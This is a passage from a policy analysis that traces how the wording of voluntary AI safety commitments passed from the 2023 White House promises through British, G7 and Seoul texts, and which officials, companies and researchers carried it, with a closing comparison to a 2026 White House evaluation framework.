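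The definition of frontier AI in the Seoul commitments goes back through the Emerging Processes paper to at least July 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's launch notice, from Anthropic (2023) and its partners, defines frontier models as those that can do many different tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

Two months later, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that are versatile and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It acknowledged that this definition built on others from "civil society and corporate actors" but didn't name any. The Forum's was very probably one of them.

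The British page was updated on 31 October, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted the definition from the September version, so the definition is about a month older than the Emerging Processes paper, which repeats it. By adding "match or", the British also included models that are only as good as the existing leaders. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

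At Bletchley, governments widened the definition of the frontier. The UK government's text of the declaration also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which might include a system built only to design molecules. The Seoul drafters returned to the earlier British version but changed "models" to "models or systems" and "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models".

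Without "today's", the definition more easily allows the frontier to move. A model that matched the world's best in May 2024 was frontier AI then. Once better models appeared, its developer could argue that the commitments no longer applied to it, although it was as capable as before.

The Frontier Model Forum later adopted a more precise rule for its own membership. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company's model therefore only has to beat those that were already in wide use a year earlier.

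### Counting the qualifiers

The table counts phrases that let a developer decide when or how far a measure applies. Each combines "as", "where" or "when" with "appropriate", "applicable", "feasible", "possible", "relevant", "needed" or "necessary". "Where appropriate and technically feasible" counts once. The totals include phrases in headings and repeated summaries, but exclude expressions such as "appropriate measures" and phrases about what governments will do.

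| Text | With "appropriate" | With another word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| White House, September 2023 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Canadian code, September 2023 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| British paper, October 2023 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The British paper is much longer than the others, at more than 10,000 words. The Hiroshima code has only about 2,000 words but roughly one qualifier per hundred, by far the highest rate. The count of qualifiers understates how tentative the British paper is, because so many of its suggestions depend on "could" and "may". It also misses American limits that are worded differently, such as the promise to report dangerous capabilities only "to the extent" that disclosure is responsible.

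Some qualifiers give companies more freedom than others. An engineer can test a company's claim that watermarking its images is not "technically feasible", but there is no comparable test for whether sharing a report is "appropriate". All four Canadian qualifiers are "as needed", each followed by a purpose such as "to mitigate harm", so they give a company less freedom than "as appropriate" would.

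In the Hiroshima code, the action on weights has no qualifiers, the action on marking content has four, and the action on vulnerabilities has three. The qualifiers and the verbs suggest that the G7 members agreed most firmly on guarding weights, or at least had the least reason to object, since developers already want to protect valuable property.

All five qualifiers in the Seoul text are in the numbered paragraphs, and the introductory list has none. The American list had both of its "as appropriate" phrases in the explanatory paragraphs. When the Seoul drafters left those paragraphs out, they lost the qualifiers and also the exemptions from marking content. Shortening a promise can therefore make it broader as well as vaguer.

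### Headings, paragraphs and general duties

The Seoul drafters took all three American headings nearly whole and nothing from the paragraphs beneath them. In the Hiroshima code, the explanations of these clauses follow the American text more closely than the headings do. The explanations share up to 20 consecutive words with it, while the headings share at most five. The G7 also moved parts of two American headings, on weights and on outside reports, into its explanations. Its heading on public reporting is an exception and keeps most of the American wording.

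The difference probably comes from how the two groups worked. The G7 had been negotiating its own headings since the summer and appears to have added much of the American detail beneath them later. The Seoul drafters fitted eight subjects into one sentence, which left no room for paragraphs. The British kept the subjects but wrote new headings and new text beneath them. The list of subjects in the headings therefore lasted better than the detail beneath them, but the wording of the headings did so only in Seoul.

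Drafters also appear to have made duties more general more often than they removed them. The three American clauses contain nine duties. In the table below, "kept" means a later text has the duty in nearly the same words, even if the verb is softer. "General" means only a broader or looser passage covers it, and "gone" means nothing does.

| White House duty | British paper | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
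|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property | General | Gone | General |
| Limit access to weights by job | General | General | General |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | General | Kept | General |
| Store weights securely | General | Kept | General |
| Mark audio and images | General | General | General |
| Develop a detection tool | General | Kept | Gone |
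| Identify the service or model in the mark | Gone | Kept | Gone |
| Work on a shared way to tell AI content apart | General | General | Gone |
| Offer bounties, contests or prizes | General | General | General |

Of the 27 results, 18 are "general", five "gone" and four "kept". All four "kept" duties, which survived nearly intact, are in the Hiroshima code, and three of the five marked "gone" are in the Seoul text. Elsewhere, drafters removed whole subjects. For example, the British left out society's greatest challenges, and the Seoul drafters cut bias and privacy.

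The result also depends on reading "general" broadly. The Seoul promise to invest in safeguards covers limiting access by job only because such a limit is one possible safeguard, and a company could leave it out without breaking the promise. If a duty survives only when ignoring it would breach the later text, then of the nine duties, only the one to mark audio and images clearly survives in the Seoul commitments.

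## The officials, companies and researchers who carried the wording

None of the four texts lists its drafters, but interviews, official reports and news stories identify many people who worked on one text and dealt with the people behind another, so they could have carried wording from one to the next. These links vary in strength. A link is documented if it appears in an official record or a participant's own account, reported if it comes from a journalist or another outsider, and inferred if it rests only on somebody's position or on matching words.

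Most of the contacts are documented. Evidence that anybody passed on a particular phrase is much rarer.

### White House staff

In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described how the July 2023 promises came about. In May, Biden and Vice President Harris brought the companies' chief executives to the White House to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. Officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies "came back in July" with the result.

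On this account both sides contributed to the text, but it is unclear who wrote what. "Came back" could mean that the companies drafted the promises themselves or only agreed to a draft by officials. Buchanan also called public reports on models a "big idea that came out of civil society", so at least one of the eight promises may have started with neither side. He became special adviser only in June, after working on technology at the National Security Council, and may have known about the May meeting second-hand.

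More senior officials ran the effort. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work that produced the commitments, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Common Sense Media was announcing his hiring, so it may have been generous to him. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, told the press that the commitments were "a good start" and that legislation was still necessary, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*. In September, Zients and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, convened the eight companies that joined later, according to the White House. These sources do not show that Reed, Zients or Raimondo wrote any of the text.

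### From Washington to the G7

The week after the companies made their promises, Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They thought the G7's work could inform a code of conduct for companies and governments.

In May 2024 Blinken's State Department used the same two verbs, in the past tense, to describe what the United States had done in the G7. Blinken and Raimondo had stated this aim about six weeks before the G7 ministers published any principles, so the department's claim was not based only on hindsight.

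Buchanan later said the plan had worked. At an event held by the think tank CSIS, he described the code as "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments our companies made to us" and said American officials had taken "the input from our industry" and made it the basis of an international agreement (transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He was listing his administration's achievements six weeks before it left office, so he had a motive to claim credit. But his account agrees with the plan of July 2023 and with the long passages the two texts share.

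A plan announced before the talks and a participant's account afterwards make it much more likely that American officials brought the American list into the talks than that a Japanese or British official copied the published version. Copying is still possible, and the comparison of the texts could not rule it out. It is not known who handed the list over or in what form.

Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on Biden's executive order, a key contact in talks with the EU. He was discussing the EU's AI Act and did not connect her with the code, so his remark is not evidence that she carried the wording.

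### The other governments in the G7 process

Two of the American companies heard about the Commission's plan for a code before their own promises were public. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) summarises a panel in Luleå on 31 May 2023, at which Margrethe Vestager of the Commission announced the code. Raimondo told the same panel that the council's work would eventually become part of the G7's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, were among the other speakers.

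Amodei asked the two governments to pay for the development of standards and tests for AI, and later to adopt a common set. Smith welcomed the idea of the EU, the G7 countries, India and Indonesia moving together. In Ford's summary, which gives each speaker only a few sentences, neither of them suggests wording for the code, so any influence they had on the text is undocumented.

Japan chaired the G7 talks. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the ministers met by video on 7 September, from 20:00 to 21:00 Japanese time. Seven countries, the EU and two international organisations took part, which allowed an average of six minutes each. That is too little time to negotiate ten principles, so officials in the working group must have settled nearly all of the text beforehand.

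As chair, Japan probably circulated the drafts, which would have given its officials more control over the wording than any other delegation had. Buchanan said the Americans launched the code "in close partnership with the Japanese government". If American officials wanted their list in the draft, they would probably have taken it to the Japanese chair. Neither government has published the drafts, so this account of the drafting is inferred from how such meetings usually work.

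The European Commission's role in the talks is also documented. The Commission says the principles "served as the basis to compile" the code. "Compile" fits a text that drafters assembled from existing material, though the Commission may have chosen the word loosely.

The OECD's secretariat attended the ministers' meeting by invitation. Its other documented roles were compiling the summer report on members' concerns before the drafting and, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, working on monitoring afterwards at the G7's request. The code contains phrases from the 2019 OECD principles, but these don't show that the secretariat wrote any of it, because any delegation could have copied them from the published document.

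### Donelan's department and the Taskforce

Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, sent the request for company policies, opened the Bletchley summit and was still in office for the Seoul summit. Her department is therefore the clearest link between the British texts. The department handled technology policy, so its officials probably also carried the British headings into the G7 draft.

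The department also housed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers the government had set up to test advanced models. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both Donelan and the Prime Minister. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September, Hogarth says that the department employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been recruited by Donelan and had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth credits him with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. Rajkumar could well have advised on the September request, but the report does not mention the request.

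Matt Clifford linked the Taskforce to the summit team, as vice chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. The two teams travelled widely and by 30 October had met ministers or senior officials from more than 30 countries, according to the Taskforce's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2023). British headings could have reached other G7 governments through those meetings as well as through the formal talks.

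Some of the Taskforce's staff had worked at the companies that Donelan was questioning. The Taskforce's first report mentions experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. The second announces that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of very advanced AI, including "safety protocols for upcoming generations of AI systems". OpenAI was preparing its own scaling policy that autumn, so Leung probably had inside knowledge of the subject.

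It is unclear whether Leung arrived in time to work on the Emerging Processes paper. The government announced her recruitment three days after publishing the paper, but the announcement covers the previous seven weeks. Donelan's use of OpenAI's phrase "risk-informed" at Bletchley does not suggest that the phrase came through Leung, because the department already had it in OpenAI's written reply.

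### Researchers and one traceable term

The best evidence that researchers supplied wording to the British government is the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". On 7 September the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced a partnership with ARC Evals (later METR) and said the team had evaluated these capabilities in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement puts the term in quotation marks.

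Seven weeks later the term appeared in the Emerging Processes paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used it in their replies to Donelan, but those came after the September announcement. The government therefore very probably learned the term from ARC Evals or from people who discussed its work. This is a strong inference, though the contact itself is documented.

Paul Christiano is the person with the most links to these texts. He ran a research team at OpenAI before co-founding ARC, whose tests are probably the source of the White House item on self-copying. He also worked with METR on the framework for scaling policies that Anthropic credited.

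Christiano, one of the idea's main authors, was among the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board. The British government announced the board 12 days before Anthropic published its scaling policy and 50 days before the Emerging Processes paper came out. Buchanan later named Christiano among the experts at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models with companies' agreement.

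All these posts are documented, but no public record shows Christiano drafting or reviewing a British text. The government set up the board to bring together AI research and national security. Three of the other members were security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Another was a family doctor. The board might have read a policy paper on company safeguards, or it might only have advised on research. Officials could also have learned about scaling policies directly from METR or Anthropic.

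The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul commitments, also sat on the board. His support does not mean he helped draft them.

So few people worked on these subjects that it is hard to credit a phrase to any one of them. Christiano and Leung had both worked at OpenAI, ARC Evals had tested models from two of the companies, and the Taskforce dealt with all of these people and groups. A term one of them used in a meeting could have reached the department by several routes within a week.

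### Who took the text to Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, and the American government was also involved. Buchanan said it had taken part in both the British and Korean summits, and he described the Seoul talks as a more concrete stage that dealt with "responsible scaling policies and the like". Blinken's speech to a United Nations audience, *Advancing Sustainable Development Through Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024), presented the company promises, the G7 code and the two summits as one continuous effort.

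American officials could have supplied the eight headings that open the Seoul text, but they didn't need to, because British officials had adapted the same list for their own paper in October 2023. The companies could also have proposed the headings, since nine of the 16 signatories had already accepted them and would have saved work and avoided new obligations by offering them again.

British officials are the most likely source for the numbered paragraphs on risk thresholds, which follow their own scaling practices. The evidence doesn't favour any of the three as the source of the eight headings. Nothing in the wording points to a Korean contribution, although South Korean officials may have shaped the text without leaving a distinctive phrase, for example by rejecting a proposed one.

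### Which companies took part in all four exercises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the original promises, answered Donelan's request and signed the Seoul commitments. Participation in the Hiroshima code is harder to count because the code had no signatories. If filing one of the first reports to the OECD in April 2025 counts as taking part, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in all four exercises. Inflection did too if publicly supporting the code is enough.

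On the day the code came out, Inflection AI issued the statement that praised it for building on the White House promises. It also said it supported the code "alongside G7 governments and a group of leading AI companies", without naming the companies. A group can hardly agree on a position within hours, so somebody had probably shown several companies the text before publication, or at least told them what was in it, though that does not mean they could change it.

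The statement also says that the code "commits us" to high standards, although the code is guidance that commits nobody. Inflection may have worded this loosely. But the code contains leftovers from what was probably an earlier draft written as promises, and Inflection's wording would make sense if the company had seen that draft.

There is only general evidence that companies proposed or edited text. Buchanan said they worked with officials on the White House promises, the British government acknowledged their help with the Emerging Processes paper, and the Korean minister made a similar statement about Seoul. The "input from our industry" that Buchanan mentioned for the G7 code was the list of promises, and he did not say that companies commented on the code itself. No public draft shows a company's changes to any of the four texts. The closest to a traceable contribution is the White House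 list of risks for red-teaming, which probably drew on OpenAI's published account of its tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a few days too late to influence the July text. Its clearest contribution was its definition of frontier models, which British officials very probably adapted. It would have been a convenient place for its members to agree on a position before later negotiations, but no public evidence shows that it negotiated any of the later texts on their behalf.

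Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and all four filed early reports on the Hiroshima code. They may have coordinated their approach, or companies with large policy teams may simply tend to take part in such initiatives.

The table grades the main links twice, once for contact between the parties and once for the passing on of wording.

| Link | Contact | Wording |
|---|---|---|
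| Companies to the White House list | Documented | Joint work documented; OpenAI's test topics inferred |
| American officials to the Hiroshima code | Documented | Documented, but only by American officials |
| European Commission to American officials at Luleå | Documented | A two-page note, reported |
| OECD to the Hiroshima code | Documented | Inferred from phrases in its 2019 principles |
| Donelan's department to the Hiroshima code | Inferred from Britain's part in the G7 | Inferred from shared headings |
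| ARC Evals to the British paper | Documented | Inferred from "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| Christiano to the British paper | Documented | Inferred from his post and his subject |
| Frontier Model Forum to the British definition | Inferred | Inferred from the definition |
| Donelan's department to the Seoul commitments | Documented | Inferred from the scaling practices |
| American officials to the Seoul commitments | Documented | Inferred from the eight headings |
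| Companies to the Seoul commitments | Documented | Joint work documented, with no phrase traced |

### Did governments or companies spread the text?

The same facts support two readings. Governments may have won promises from reluctant companies and then spread them abroad, or companies may have settled on promises they could easily keep and welcomed governments adopting the same wording elsewhere, since it might take the place of stricter rules.

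It is hard to tell whether officials or companies proposed the July 2023 commitments, because a company can refuse any voluntary promise. If officials asked for ten promises and the companies rejected two, the remaining eight would look the same as eight the companies had offered themselves. Only the record of the negotiation would show the difference, and that record is not public.

The strongest evidence that governments, rather than companies, spread the wording is that officials took the initiative. Blinken and Raimondo announced that they would take the promises to the G7, and Buchanan said American officials had done so. His motto was "lead with substance", which meant arriving at international talks with a text or proposal in hand. Governments also added demands that the companies had not accepted in July and that a campaign run by the companies would hardly have included. The British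 suggested that companies notify officials before releasing a risky model, and the G7 wanted developers to reduce the risks that their tests revealed.

The content of the promises gives the company reading better support. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, said experts thought the promises matched what the companies already did. The report called them "largely the lowest common denominator". The promises did not restrain the companies' plans, and the companies already had a commercial reason to guard their code.

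The report said the companies had two motives. They wanted to forestall or shape new laws, and to show that they were handling the technology responsibly. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) also noted that the promises fell far short of bills then before Congress and could become a reason to delay those bills. The New York Times described such a delay as unlikely. The United States still had no national AI regulation in 2026, but this doesn't show that the promises caused the delay, because Congress had many other reasons for failing to agree.

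Some companies openly wanted other countries to copy the text. On the day of the announcement, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the promises would "create a model for other governments to follow". Google DeepMind hoped the British summit would win international support for the promises. Buchanan said companies constantly told the White House they did not want 50 standards in the United States and 193 around the world. A company that sells one model in many countries saves money if every government asks for the same tests.

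Victor Menaldo, a political economist quoted by Michigan Public, suspected that established firms had another advantage, because they could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The eight companies that joined in September apparently got some changes, including a scope clause that suited smaller developers, but others had already fixed the headings of the list they were joining.

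These statements show that the companies had a motive and approved of the result, but not that any company took the text to Tokyo, London or Seoul. Clegg was also endorsing a plan that the White House had announced in the same document as the promises.

Government influence better explains the step from Washington to the G7, because officials announced the plan, attended the talks and later claimed credit for the result. Company influence better explains why the text contained so little for anyone to resist. Either could explain the Seoul step, where most of the changes to the British scaling practices made them easier for companies to accept. Companies may have asked for those changes, or officials may have made them in advance to get 16 signatures in time for the summit.

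### A better documented case in 2026

The public knows much more about who commented, and when, on the voluntary framework that the Trump administration prepared in 2026. The work began after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, according to Fortune (2026). Officials wanted companies to let the government examine such models before release.

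A leaked early draft of the president's order would have allowed the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing in May. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) relays a Politico report that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned him that voluntary checks would work like a licensing system and slow releases. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that lowered the limit to 30 days.

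The revision cut the maximum period by two thirds, in the direction Sacks wanted, but his influence on the number is inferred. The reports describe his general objection, not a request for 30 days.

Officials then wrote the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials reviewed the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had said the framework was complete, but Forlini described the document at the meeting as a current draft, so the larger group may still have been able to change it.

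The only evidence for July 2023 is Buchanan's statement that officials and companies worked together, and a press report of one draft. In 2026 reporters identified three companies that commented on a draft, the stage at which they commented, and several of the companies that saw it afterwards. The 2026 reporting is far more specific, though it is not an official record.

Anyone can read the texts of 2023 and 2024, but the White House declined to publish the 2026 framework and classified the threshold that determines which models it covers. Outsiders know who commented but cannot check whether the wording changed as a result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

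The 2026 case shows that a list of official commenters can be incomplete. The most visible change in 2026 followed objections from Sacks, who no longer held the adviser's post and made his case to Trump directly. The case doesn't show what happened in 2023, under a different president and with less capable models, but similar conversations then would have left no trace in any of the four texts.
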